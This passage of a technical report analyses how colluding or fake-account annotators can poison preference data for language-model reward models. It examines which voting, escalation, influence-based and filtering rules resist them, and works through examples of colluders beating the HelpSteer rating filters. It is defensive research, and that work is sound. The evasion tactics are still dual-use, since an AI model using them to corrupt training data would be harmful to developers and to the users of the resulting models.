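Random assignment also doesn't help if annotators consult the same source, such as a chatbot, while they vote. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors lost their work on OpenAI's models for using AI to do it. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, but an annotator who only asks a chatbot which response is better leaves no wording to inspect.

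Suppose 30% of annotators pass each comparison to the same chatbot, which agrees with the human majority on 80% of comparisons. The other annotators judge for themselves and are right 70% of the time. A single vote is then right 73% of the time, so the data look slightly better than if everyone judged for themselves. But on the comparisons that the chatbot gets wrong, only 49% of votes are right, so adding votes makes a correct majority slightly less likely. A majority of five votes is right 84.4% of the time overall, compared with 87.4% if errors were independent. With a very large number of votes, accuracy would fall to 80%, the same as the chatbot's. On the one comparison in five that the chatbot gets wrong, these annotators have the same effect as if 30% of annotators were colluding, though none of them means any harm.

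Guo and Kong (2025) prove in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* that, as long as the adversaries' share of the panel stays below a certain limit, the worst-case loss of the best possible method depends on that share and not on the number of experts. They assume that the honest experts are equally accurate but may make correlated mistakes, and that the adversaries know the truth, see every honest report and coordinate. A panel of 500 therefore has no better guarantee than a panel of five with the same share of adversaries, because the honest experts might all have copied one faulty source, and the extra experts would then add no information.

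Their best method for giving a probability is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports, where k is the number of adversaries, and average the rest. With five votes and one adversary, a 4–1 split gives the majority answer a probability of 1, and a 3–2 split gives it two thirds. Majority voting also did well when they combined image classifiers and scored the results by absolute error. Colluders have much less power under random assignment than in this model, because they can't see the other votes or choose which comparisons they vote on.

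### Adding colluders

A vote on a flagged comparison comes from an honest annotator with probability $1-a$, and is then right with probability $p$. A colluder who recognises the comparison always votes for the wrong answer. A randomly drawn vote is therefore right with probability

$$q = (1-a)\,p$$

where $q$ now stands for the accuracy of a vote and no longer for the reward model's prediction. The majority formula still applies, with $q$ in place of $p$. Extra votes help if $q$ is above one half and hurt if it is below. Setting $(1-a)p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives the breakdown share:

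$$a^* = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

| Honest accuracy $p$ | Breakdown share | Colluders needed to exceed it in a pool of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 101 |
| 0.84 | 40.5% | 81 |
| 0.70 | 28.6% | 58 |
| 0.60 | 16.7% | 34 |
| 0.55 | 9.1% | 19 |

Colluders need half the votes only if honest annotators never make mistakes, because honest annotators' wrong answers add to the colluders' total. In a pool of 100 people with 29 colluders and $p = 0.7$, about 50 of the 71 honest annotators would give the right answer and 21 the wrong one. The 29 colluders bring the wrong votes to about 50 too, very slightly more than the right ones.

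In the running example, 20 of 200 annotators collude and the algorithm has flagged 1,000 comparisons. If honest annotators never err, colluders decide about 100 flagged comparisons when each gets one vote, 28 when each gets three and about 9 when each gets five. The last figure is closer to 8 if the five voters must be different people, because every colluder drawn leaves fewer in the pool. This is the best case for the defence. The table below repeats the calculation for less accurate honest annotators and counts all wrong answers, including honest mistakes.

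| Honest accuracy $p$ | No colluders, one vote | No colluders, five votes | 10% colluders, one vote | 10% colluders, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.84 | 16.0% | 3.2% | 24.4% | 9.7% |
| 0.70 | 30.0% | 16.3% | 37.0% | 26.7% |
| 0.55 | 45.0% | 40.7% | 50.5% | 50.9% |

At $p = 0.7$, going from one vote to five cuts the total error from 37% to 26.7%, but increases the part of the error that colluders add. With one vote, they raise the error from 30% to 37%, or 7 points. With five votes, they raise it from 16.3% to 26.7%, or 10.4 points.

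When each comparison gets one vote, a colluder can spoil only the comparisons he or she receives. With five votes, a colluder and two honest annotators who are wrong can form a majority. Voting corrects honest mistakes well when honest accuracy, $p$, is well above one half, but colluders lower overall accuracy towards one half, where voting corrects little. If a tenth of the pool colludes, the colluders add about 8 percentage points of error at $p = 0.8$, with either one vote or five. At higher values of $p$, they add less error with five votes than with one, and at lower values they add more. At $p = 0.7$, the added error grows to about 10.8 points with nine votes, then begins to fall as more votes are added.

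The errors that colluders add matter more than their number suggests, because they all serve one goal, while honest annotators' errors partly cancel out. At $p = 0.7$, these added errors make up 19% of all errors on flagged comparisons with one vote and 39% with five. A developer who measured only average label accuracy would see the defence working but miss that a larger share of the remaining errors was coordinated.

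At $p = 0.55$ the colluding share of 10% is above the breakdown share of 9.1%, so extra votes make the answer worse. The error rate rises very little with five votes and reaches only about 54% with 101. The larger problem is that the developer pays for five votes and gets no improvement in accuracy. All these figures are calculated from assumed values of $a$ and $p$, and they assume that every colluder can recognise every useful comparison.

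Even when voting works, a few votes per comparison will leave some labels wrong. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) considers a pool in which 70% of annotators are perfect and the other 30% may answer in any way. Majority voting can get every label right with high probability, but the number of votes needed per example grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. In the running example with perfect honest annotators, a 95% chance of no false label requires 15 votes on each of the 1,000 flagged comparisons. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this growth by alternating between training classifiers and collecting votes, using the classifiers learned so far to help decide where more votes are needed. Their proof requires a true answer that some classifier in a known family reproduces exactly, and preference data do not offer one.

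An annotator who ignores the task does much less damage than one who deliberately picks the wrong answer. If a share $b$ of annotators choose at random, a vote is right with probability $(1-b)p + b/2$, which stays above one half whenever $p$ does. With $p = 0.7$ and 30% of annotators choosing at random, a vote is right 64% of the time, so extra votes still help. If that 30% deliberately choose the wrong answer instead, a vote is right 49% of the time.

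Cox spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response, to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. The account is anonymous and describes one person acting alone, so it is evidence of deliberate false labels but not of collusion. On a given comparison, though, the formula treats coordinated and uncoordinated wrong votes the same way.

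A developer could also skip the majority vote and train on all five answers separately, which avoids exaggerating a preference when honest people disagree. If they split 60 to 40 on a large group of similar comparisons, training on individual votes leads to a fitted score gap of $\ln(60/40)$, or 0.41. Five-vote majorities choose the popular response 68.3% of the time, which raises the gap to 0.77. Sheng and colleagues describe a general method of this kind, which keeps a weighted copy of each example for every label it received.

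However, training on every answer includes the colluders' answers. If honest annotators are unanimous and a tenth of the pool colludes, training on individual votes keeps the gap at $\ln 9$, or 2.2, however many votes the developer collects. Training on five-vote majorities raises it to about 4.8, because taking the majority discards most of the false votes. Keeping all the votes also may not preserve disagreement in practice. *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly on divided comparisons as on those where annotators agreed, even when the training data contained every individual vote.

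### Easy comparisons and divided ones

The breakdown share applies to one comparison at a time. Honest accuracy $p$ differs between comparisons, so using an average can hide a failure. Suppose honest accuracy is 0.95 on half of the flagged comparisons and 0.55 on the other half, and 20% of the pool colludes. The average accuracy of 0.75 would put the breakdown share at 33%, so the developer seems safe.

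A random vote is right 76% of the time on the easy half and 44% of the time on the divided half, so a majority vote is more accurate than a single vote on the easy half and less accurate on the divided half. Averaged over both halves, accuracy rises from 60% with one vote to 65% with five and peaks at about 66% with nine. With more votes it declines towards 50%, which is worse than a single vote, because the majority becomes almost always right on the easy half and almost always wrong on the divided half.

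The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann that covers such mixtures. Larger groups do better if voters' accuracy is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy then approaches the share of questions on which voters tend to be right, plus half the share on which they are evenly divided. In the example, accuracy is 6 points below one half on half of the comparisons and never 6 points above, so the condition fails and the theorem does not guarantee that adding annotators helps.

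Colluders have reason to prefer comparisons that divide honest annotators, because they need fewer votes to change the result and a false answer looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. A wrong label on a near-tie may do little harm, since almost half of honest annotators would have chosen it anyway. The dangerous comparisons are those where a small majority of honest annotators has noticed something important, such as a subtle error in medical advice, and the rest have missed it. Honest accuracy on such a comparison could be 0.55 even though the two responses differ greatly in quality.

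### Fake accounts and self-chosen tasks

So far, each vote has had probability $a$ of coming from a colluder, because the developer assigns comparisons at random. Some crowdsourcing platforms instead let workers choose from a list of open tasks. In the running example, five votes on each flagged comparison and one on each of the others make 14,000 votes, or 70 per annotator, so the 20 colluders cast 1,400. Three votes are a majority of five, so colluders who can choose their comparisons and reach them first can decide 466 flagged comparisons, compared with about 9 under random assignment.

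Fake accounts weaken majority voting as a defence even when annotators are assigned at random. The 2022 survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* uses the term Sybil fraud for one attacker running many worker accounts, which compete with independent workers for tasks and may crowd them out. If a developer sends a comparison to five accounts and one person controls three of them, the developer pays for five opinions but gets only three, and that person's opinion decides the result.

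Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade such accounts for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for training AI. One man said he received ten ready-to-use false accounts a day. Another, who managed a team in Kenya, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Sellers get past location checks with residential proxies, which route traffic through a home connection in the right country, and they recruit people there to supply identity documents.

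These claims deserve some scepticism, since the reporters paid one seller for an account and never received it. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that Outlier's checks catch many fakes, and the company told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies identities and investigates suspicious accounts. The people in these groups wanted Western rates of pay, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they gave false answers on purpose. But the same methods would work for colluders. If each of the 20 colluders in the running example obtained three more accounts, they would hold 80 of 260, or 31%, which is above the breakdown share at $p = 0.7$. The seller who cheated the reporters had first asked for $70 per account, and at that price the 60 extra accounts would cost $4,200.

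Developers can also have good reasons not to assign comparisons at random. A comparison of two answers about drug interactions should go to annotators who know about medicine, and there are few of them. Suppose 12 of the 200 annotators are nurses, five of the nurses collude and nobody else does. Colluders are then 2.5% of the workforce but 42% of those eligible to judge medical comparisons. If the developer draws five nurses at random for each medical comparison, colluders will be the majority on 31% of these comparisons.

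## Rules for deciding which comparisons get more votes

The calculations so far gave every flagged comparison the same number of votes, regardless of its difficulty or how the first annotators voted. A developer with a limited budget can usually do better by collecting fewer votes on comparisons that don't need them. An allocation rule can identify these from the votes already cast, a model's predictions or the comparison's influence. If the pool includes colluders, the choice of rule also affects security, because a rule that responds to votes gives them some control over which comparisons receive more scrutiny.

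### Fixed numbers and escalation

Under the simplest rule, the developer chooses $k$ in advance and sends each flagged comparison to $k$ annotators drawn at random. Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) call this round-robin labelling in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* and describe it as, to their knowledge, the typical practice. It is also fast, because a developer who fixes the assignments beforehand can send out every question at once, as Karger, Oh and Shah (2013) point out in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*.

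Escalation starts with fewer votes and adds more only where the first ones disagree. Suppose the developer in the running example collects two votes on each of the 1,000 flagged comparisons, and three more wherever those two differ. If a tenth of the pool colludes and honest annotators never err, the first two votes differ on 180 comparisons, so the average is 2.54 votes per comparison. About 15 comparisons end up with false labels, compared with 28 if every comparison gets three votes and 9 if every comparison gets five. Escalation therefore leaves fewer false labels than a fixed three votes while using fewer votes on average.

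On about ten of the 15 comparisons that still have false labels, both of the first two votes came from colluders. Two colluders who agree look exactly like two honest annotators who agree, so the developer never asks for a third vote. Collecting more votes on the 180 disputed comparisons can correct only the other five. A fixed 15 votes per comparison would probably leave no false labels, whereas this form of escalation leaves ten however much the developer spends later. If colluders cast 30% of the votes, it leaves 90.

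Starting with more votes helps. When a tenth of the pool colludes, the first three votes all come from colluders on only about one comparison in 1,000. If the developer wants a majority of five and the first three annotators agree, collection can stop because two more votes cannot change the result. Collecting the last two votes only when the first three are split lowers the average from 5 votes to 3.54 in this example and produces the same labels. Escalation does harm only when it stops before the intended majority is certain, or when the first few votes happen to match on a comparison that needed many more.

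Escalation also sends most of its extra votes to near-ties, where each one improves accuracy least. This happens because two honest annotators disagree about half the time when honest accuracy is 0.55, but less than a tenth of the time when it is 0.95. Colluders could make this worse by dissenting on comparisons they don't care about. Each such dissent would use up three of the developer's votes, though it would also damage the colluder's record.

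### Uncertainty about the label and about the model

A refinement of escalation ranks all comparisons by how evenly their votes are split and keeps collecting votes on the most divided ones. Sheng and colleagues tested this rule and reported it under the heading "What Not To Do". It picked useful examples at first, but eventually did worse than giving every example the same number of labels, because it spent most of the labels on a small set of examples. If annotators are right 60% of the time, an example with 600 votes one way and 400 the other still looks divided, although the majority answer is almost certainly right. An example with three matching votes looks settled, although the answer has only a 77% chance of being right, and the rule never goes back to it if the answer is wrong. The rule failed in this test even though the annotators made independent mistakes and none were colluding.

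Their better rule measures how likely it is that the leading answer is the wrong one. Suppose $u$ annotators have picked A and $v$ have picked B, with $u > v$. Let $x$ be the share of the whole pool that would pick A, and assume that before any votes every value of $x$ is equally likely. After the votes, $x$ follows a Beta distribution, and the label uncertainty is the probability that A is really the minority choice:

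$$\text{label uncertainty} = P\left(x < \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad x \sim \text{Beta}(u+1,\; v+1)$$

This is 6% for three votes to none and 2% for 60 votes to 40, so the larger but more divided set correctly comes lower on the list.

A second score is based on a model's predictions instead of the votes on the example. Sheng and colleagues trained ten decision trees on the noisy labels and averaged their predicted probabilities. The nearer the average was to one half, the higher the score. They then combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, which is low if either the votes or the predictions show little uncertainty.

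To compare these rules, they took 12 standard datasets, hid the true labels and simulated annotators who were right 60% of the time. Every example started with three labels, and each rule then chose where to add two more at a time. Classifiers trained on the results averaged 73.7% accuracy with equal numbers of labels, 76.4% with label uncertainty, 78.8% with model uncertainty and 79.5% with the combination. Model uncertainty alone did worse than equal numbers on two of the datasets, but the combination beat equal numbers on all 12. In the later paper, Ipeirotis and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight datasets with a different measure of performance, and the combination again beat equal numbers on all of them.

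The later paper also explains why model uncertainty works, and the explanation is relevant to colluders. Ordinary active learning uses a model's predictions on unlabelled data to find gaps in what it has learned. Here the model makes predictions on the same examples that trained it. A wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar examples, which makes the model less certain about all of them, so wrong labels tend to get high scores. Ipeirotis and colleagues call this "self-healing". They tested the explanation by scoring each example with a model that had not trained on it, and then with a model trained on perfect labels. Neither version worked nearly as well.

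Self-healing needs correctly labelled neighbours. A comparison unlike any other has none, and a flexible model may confidently fit its false label. Such comparisons often have high flip influence. Label uncertainty has a different limitation. As Ipeirotis and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that annotators are not adversarial, so their accuracy never falls below one half. They also propose a score without that explicit assumption, but it still estimates annotators' accuracy on each example by treating the majority label as correct.

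### The optimistic knowledge gradient

A developer can choose comparisons by how much the next vote would help, instead of by how doubtful the label is. In *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014) start from the same Beta distribution and calculate how one more vote would change the chance of having the right label.

When a comparison has one vote for each answer, the chance of being right is 50%, and a further vote for either answer would raise it to 68.75%, a gain of 18.75 points. If a comparison has two votes for A and none for B, the chance of being right is 87.5%. Another vote for A, which has probability 3/4, would raise it by 6.25 points, and a vote for B, which has probability 1/4, would lower it by 18.75 points, so the expected gain is zero.

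The standard method, called the knowledge gradient, gives the next vote to the item with the largest expected gain. If one answer is ahead on an item, a single vote can at most produce a tie, so it cannot replace the current answer with a better one. Once the method has broken all the ties, every expected gain is therefore zero. Chen and colleagues prove that if the method then picks the first item on the list, it keeps picking that item however large the budget.

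They solve this by scoring each item by the better of its two possible outcomes. The item with two matching votes then scores 6.25 points instead of zero. They prove that under this optimistic rule every item eventually gets as many votes as it needs, and accuracy approaches 100% as the budget grows. The proof assumes that most annotators would give the right answer on each item.

The rule handles near-ties sensibly when votes are limited. Chen and colleagues simulated 21 items, ranging from unanimous to evenly split, with an average of 5, 15 or 50 votes per item. At an average of 5, the rule gave fewer votes to the most ambiguous items than to moderately ambiguous ones, where it had a better chance of finding the right answer. The evenly split item received the most votes only when the average was 50.

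The table compares three scores for different sets of votes. A higher score means that a comparison gets its next vote sooner.

| Votes so far | Entropy of the votes (bits) | Label uncertainty | Optimistic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.188 |
| 2–1 | 0.92 | 0.313 | 0.125 |
| 1–0 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 3–0 | 0.00 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 60–40 | 0.97 | 0.023 | 0.004 |

All three scores depend only on the votes. If three colluders agree on a comparison, its optimistic gain is a quarter of what it would be after a 2–1 split. The rule is still safer than strict escalation, because the scores of other comparisons fall as they receive votes, so a 3–0 comparison eventually reaches the top of the list. But if the budget allows only a few votes per comparison, it may run out before then.

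Chen and colleagues also describe a version that selects the annotator along with the question and gives priority to annotators who seem reliable. This version gives up random assignment, so a developer worried about collusion should be wary of it.

### Weighing influence against the chance of error

None of these rules takes account of how much damage a wrong label would do. To include it, let $w_i$ be the size of the flip influence of comparison $i$, $k_i$ the number of votes it gets, and $q_i$ the probability that a randomly drawn vote on it is right, colluders included. With $M_k(q)$ for the accuracy of a majority of $k$, as before, the developer wants to

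$$\text{minimise } \sum_i w_i\left[1 - M_{k_i}(q_i)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \le B$$

where $B$ is the total number of votes the developer can afford. In words, the aim is to make the sum of influence times error probability as small as possible.

Votes should come in pairs, for the reason that defeats the plain knowledge gradient: a second vote can only confirm the first or produce a tie. Raising the number of votes from $2j-1$ to $2j+1$ reduces the weighted error by

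$$w_i\,(2q_i - 1)\binom{2j-1}{j}\left[q_i(1-q_i)\right]^j$$

The gain from the first extra pair of votes, which takes a comparison from one vote to three, is $w_i\,q_i(1-q_i)(2q_i-1)$. The procedure calculates this gain for every comparison, gives two more votes to the comparison with the largest gain, recalculates that comparison's gain for the next pair, and repeats until the budget runs out. As long as $q_i$ is above one half, each further pair on a comparison adds less than the one before, so the procedure always finds the best overall allocation.

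Suppose one comparison has weight 10 and $q = 0.55$, and another has weight 4 and $q = 0.75$. The first extra pair of votes is worth $10 \times 0.55 \times 0.45 \times 0.10$, or about 0.25, on the more influential comparison and $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 \times 0.50 = 0.375$ on the less influential one. The less influential comparison therefore gets its extra votes first. Its second pair would be worth only 0.21, so the next two votes go to the more influential comparison.

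Two more votes on a near-tie achieve very little. For a given weight, the first extra pair of votes helps most when $q$ is about 0.79. It doesn't help at all when $q$ is 0.5, because the majority is then no better than a coin toss, or when $q$ is 1, because there are no errors to correct.

In the running example, suppose 100 of the 1,000 flagged comparisons have weight 10 and the other 900 have weight 1. Honest annotators never err, so $q = 0.9$ throughout. Giving each comparison five votes takes 5,000 votes and leaves an expected weighted error of 16.3. With the same budget, the influence rule gives seven votes to each of the 100 heaviest comparisons, five to each of 800 others and three to each of the last 100. The expected weighted error falls by about a quarter, to 12.4. The expected number of false labels rises from 8.6 to 9.9, but fewer of them are on the comparisons with weight 10.

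Comparisons with ten times the influence received only two to four extra votes here, because each additional pair of votes corrects so few of the remaining errors. The influence estimates therefore don't have to be very accurate. With $q = 0.9$, overestimating a comparison's influence by a factor of two would give it at most one unnecessary pair. Accuracy matters more when $q$ is closer to one half, because successive pairs are then almost equally valuable.

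Setting priority by flip influence improves security because colluders cannot lower a comparison's priority by agreeing on it. A comparison's flip influence doesn't depend on its own votes. If colluders cast the first three votes on a comparison with a target of seven, the developer still collects at least one more. Colluders could affect the influence estimates only indirectly, through earlier false labels that have already shaped the model.

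A developer can keep this advantage and still save money by stopping early. A comparison's influence sets its target number of votes, $k$, and collection ends once one answer has more than half of $k$. Colluders who vote the same way can then end the vote early only on comparisons where they already have a majority.

Estimating $q_i$ is harder. Before the votes come in, the developer has to guess it from similar comparisons or use an average for the pool, and its value depends on the unknown share of annotators who collude. In the example with weights 10 and 4, if 10% of annotators collude, the $q$ values of 0.55 and 0.75 correspond to honest accuracies of about 0.61 and 0.83. If 20% collude, the heavier comparison's $q$ drops to 0.49, and extra votes on it do slight harm. The developer should then stop buying votes for it and either leave it out of training or get an answer from outside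 the pool.

The sum also counts each error separately, so it leaves out the joint influence of several false labels. A developer could reduce this problem by grouping near-identical comparisons and giving each one a share of its group's influence, but would have to find the groups first.

### How much early answers help

Choosing votes one at a time is slower and more complicated than fixing them all in advance, so a developer needs to know how much it saves. Two theoretical papers seem to give opposite answers.

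Karger and colleagues prove that adaptive assignment, which uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next, makes little difference. In their model each annotator $j$ has a fixed probability $p_j$ of being right on any question, and a single number describes the quality of the crowd:

$$\sigma^2 = \text{average of } (2p_j - 1)^2$$

The quality of the annotator pool, $\sigma^2$, equals 1 if everyone is always right and 0 if everyone guesses. To reduce the error rate to $\varepsilon$, a developer needs a number of votes per question proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\sigma^2$. Karger and colleagues give a method that achieves this with all assignments fixed in advance, and show that no adaptive method can reduce the number of votes needed by more than a constant factor.

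The proof assumes that all questions are equally hard. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, drop that assumption. They give each question $i$ its own probability that a perfectly careful annotator would choose the majority answer. If we write this as $p_i$, like honest accuracy, their measure of how easy the question is becomes

$$\lambda_i = (2p_i - 1)^2$$

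The number of votes a question needs is proportional to $1/\lambda_i$. At $p_i = 0.9$ the value of $\lambda_i$ is 0.64, and at $p_i = 0.6$ it is 0.04, so the harder question needs 16 times as many votes for the same accuracy. For $N$ questions, the total budgets scale as

$$\text{adaptive: } \frac{N}{\lambda\,\sigma^2}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{fixed in advance: } \frac{N}{\lambda_{\min}\,\sigma^2}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

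Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the value for the hardest question and $\lambda$ is the harmonic mean, which is one divided by the average of $1/\lambda_i$. A developer who cannot tell in advance which questions are hard has to buy as many votes for every question as the hardest one needs, whereas an adaptive developer's cost depends on the average number of votes the questions need.

Their adaptive scheme works in rounds. In the first round, every question goes to a small number of annotators. An algorithm estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with others, and gives each question a confidence score based on the weighted votes. If the score passes a threshold, the question gets its final label and leaves the process. The remaining questions go to new annotators in later rounds. Questions in each harder group receive at least twice as many votes per round as those in the previous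 group. The last round has no threshold, and every remaining question gets whichever label is ahead.

Khetan and Oh simulated 1,800 questions at three levels of difficulty, with 30% of annotators always correct and 70% guessing. To reduce the error rate to 0.2%, the fixed scheme needed 360 answers per question and the adaptive scheme needed about 180, compared with the 158 or so that the theory had predicted. When three quarters of the questions were easy, the theory predicted that the adaptive scheme would need only about a fifth as many answers as the fixed one. These are far more answers than anyone is likely to collect for a preference comparison. The proof for the adaptive scheme also assumes that the developer knows the average difficulty of the remaining questions exactly.

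The two results are compatible. If all questions are equally hard, $\lambda$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are equal, and so are the two budgets. Early answers then give no reason to collect more votes on one question than on another, except that chance may have left it undecided. Stopping early, for example at three votes when they agree, can still reduce the budget by a constant factor, but it doesn't change how the budget grows as the target error falls. Preference comparisons vary greatly in difficulty, so Khetan and Oh's model fits them better.

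Karger and colleagues also assume that annotators come and go and that a developer cannot return to a good one. They expect adaptive methods to do much better with a fixed pool of identifiable annotators, but warn that no method of tracking annotators is foolproof, since anyone can open a new account.

Neither paper models colluders who lie only on selected questions. An annotator who is always wrong contributes as much to $\sigma^2$ as one who is always right, because an algorithm that detects the pattern can reverse the answers. But reversing all of a colluder's answers would also reverse the honest ones, which are the majority. The adaptive scheme also has the same weakness as escalation. If the few annotators in the first round are all colluders with good records, the comparison looks easy and gets a final label and no more votes. Both papers also measure the average error over all questions,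 so a mistake on a harmless question counts as much as one on a dangerous question.

### The rule behind HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an escalation rule that NVIDIA used on a real dataset. Three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated the response too. The average was 3.41 annotators per response, which implies that about one response in five needed the extra pair.

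NVIDIA then kept only the three ratings that agreed most with one another. If those differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness for either response to a prompt, it dropped both responses, which removed about 10% of the data. Its vendor, Scale AI, also removed ratings from annotators who consistently disagreed with others. In all, about half of the ratings were left out of the final dataset.

Agreement on helpfulness (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.465 early in the project to 0.706 after these and other improvements, such as clearer guidelines, and to 0.791 after the final filter. Part of this increase is automatic, because discarding ratings that disagree raises agreement whether or not the remaining ratings are right. Reward models trained on the data did very well on a standard benchmark, which is better evidence, although the responses and the rating method had also changed since the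 first HelpSteer dataset.

The rule makes sense as a way to remove careless ratings, and Wang and colleagues don't present it as a defence against collusion. When annotators collude, keeping the three most similar ratings can give a worse result than averaging all five. Suppose three honest annotators rate a bad response 0, 1 and 3, and two colluders both rate it 4. The three most similar ratings are 3, 4 and 4, which differ by only 1 point, so the response passes the final filter with an average of 3.7. The average of all five ratings is 2.4, and the average of the honest ratings is 1.3.

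The rule favors ratings that agree, which helps colluders because they can agree perfectly, while honest annotators usually differ a little. Two colluders on a panel of five are enough to control the result if one honest rating is close to theirs and the honest ratings are spread out. If a tenth of the pool colludes, 8.1% of such panels contain two or more colluders, but only 0.9% contain three or more, which is a majority. The rule often still works with two colluders. For example, if the honest ratings were 0, 1 and 1, it would keep those three and discard the colluders' ratings.

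Colluders can also avoid triggering the extra ratings. If two of the first three annotators are colluders and the honest one is likely to give a 1, they can both give a 3 instead of a 4. The ratings then differ by exactly 2 points, so no one else joins, and the average is 2.3.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues again used three to five annotators, selected the three most similar votes and excluded samples where those three differed by more than 2. But annotators now compare two responses directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. This change happens to remove most of the weakness. Three honest annotators who prefer the same response can differ by at most 2 points, while a group with one honest annotator and two colluders on the other side must differ by at least 2. Against three honest annotators who agree on the winner,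 two colluders can at best form a group whose votes are equally similar, such as −1, 1 and 1. NVIDIA averages the three votes and rounds the result, which gives 0 here, and it doesn't use zeros to train reward models. To get a false label into training, the colluders need an honest annotator to choose the wrong response, as in an ordinary majority vote.

Colluders could also exploit a rule in the newer dataset that removes a comparison if even one annotator marks it as having no valid response. A single colluder could therefore delete an influential comparison, and extra votes make this easier. If a tenth of the pool is colluding, the chance that at least one annotator is a colluder is 27% with three annotators and 41% with five. Deleting a comparison usually does less damage than reversing it, but colluders could use this to remove most of the comparisons of a rare kind.

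### Selected questions and unreliable trainers

Erskine and colleagues come closer to the full defence, because they select questions by uncertainty and put them to several trainers of unequal reliability. Their setting is much simpler than language-model training. An agent learns to play small grid games or to control the blood glucose of a simulated diabetes patient, and it receives an ordinary reward from the environment as well as the trainers' feedback. After each episode, an algorithm calculates the uncertainty about whether each action was the best available. It sends the most uncertain actions to the trainers, who say whether each was right or wrong.

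The four simulated trainers gave correct feedback 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The algorithm wasn't given these figures, so it estimated each trainer's reliability as the answers came in and weighted the answers accordingly. In a separate test without question selection, agents that wrongly assumed 80% reliability learned poorly, while agents that estimated reliability learned well even when it was only 20%.

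Asking about uncertain actions worked better than asking about random ones when success depended on a few critical choices. In the most constrained version of a frozen-lake game, the learning score rose from 19.1 with random questions to 26.4. In an open version with many routes to the goal, it rose only from 32.9 to 34.8, and in a taxi game it hardly changed. In the glucose task, the share of time three simulated patients spent in the healthy range rose from 49.5% to 54.4% for a child, from 69.6% to 75.6% for an adolescent and from 80.4% to 88.6% for an adult.

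These results support asking people about uncertain decisions even if some of the answers are unreliable, but they provide little evidence about collusion. The worst trainer was wrong 70% of the time, but at random and on every kind of question. Such a trainer is easy to identify, and even useful once the algorithm reverses the answers. Colluders would answer almost every question correctly and agree on wrong answers to the ones they chose to target. The experiments also compared ways of choosing questions rather than numbers of votes per question, and they used entropy instead of influence. Erskine and colleagues say that any real application would need testing against adversarial teachers, and that they don't yet have a method for measuring robustness.

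No published experiment appears to have tested whether giving more votes to high-influence comparisons protects language model preference data against colluding annotators. The evidence comes from calculations like the ones above and from separate experiments on influence estimates, repeated labelling and poisoned labels. A direct test would have to compare influence-based allocation with escalation and with giving every comparison the same number of votes, at the same total cost, against colluders who know which rule the developer is using.

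## Weighted majority and the Dawid–Skene model

A plain majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally, which is why the panel with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 did slightly worse than its best member alone. In a weighted majority, each vote counts in proportion to the annotator's estimated reliability. (An online-learning algorithm by Littlestone and Warmuth has the same name but works differently.) To set the weights, a developer has to know how reliable each annotator is, but often has only the votes to judge from. The Dawid–Skene model uses those votes to estimate the right answers and the annotators' error rates together.

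### The best weights for known accuracies

Suppose annotator $j$ is right with probability $p_j$, the annotators make mistakes independently, and A and B are equally likely to be the right answer before anyone votes. If A is right, the probability of a given set of votes is the product of $p_j$ for everyone who chose A and $1-p_j$ for everyone who chose B. If B is right, the two factors swap places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

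$$\frac{P(\text{votes}\mid A\text{ right})}{P(\text{votes}\mid B\text{ right})} = \prod_{j\text{ chose }A}\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\;\Bigg/\prod_{j\text{ chose }B}\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

The votes favour A if this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best rule is to give each annotator the weight

$$w_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

and choose the answer with the larger total. The weight is the log-odds that the annotator is right. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. No other rule is right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every possible set of votes.

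An annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of $\ln 9$, or 2.20. One with an accuracy of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, and five of them have a total of 2.03, so one annotator at 0.9 outvotes five at 0.6 who all choose the other response. The lone annotator is right in only 54% of such splits, and a sixth opponent would reverse the result. But the five rarely all agree on a wrong answer, so following the best annotator works well overall. This panel of six is right 90% of the time with log-odds weights and 77% of the time with equal votes, if a coin toss settles ties. With equal votes, it would take about 40 annotators at 0.6 for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

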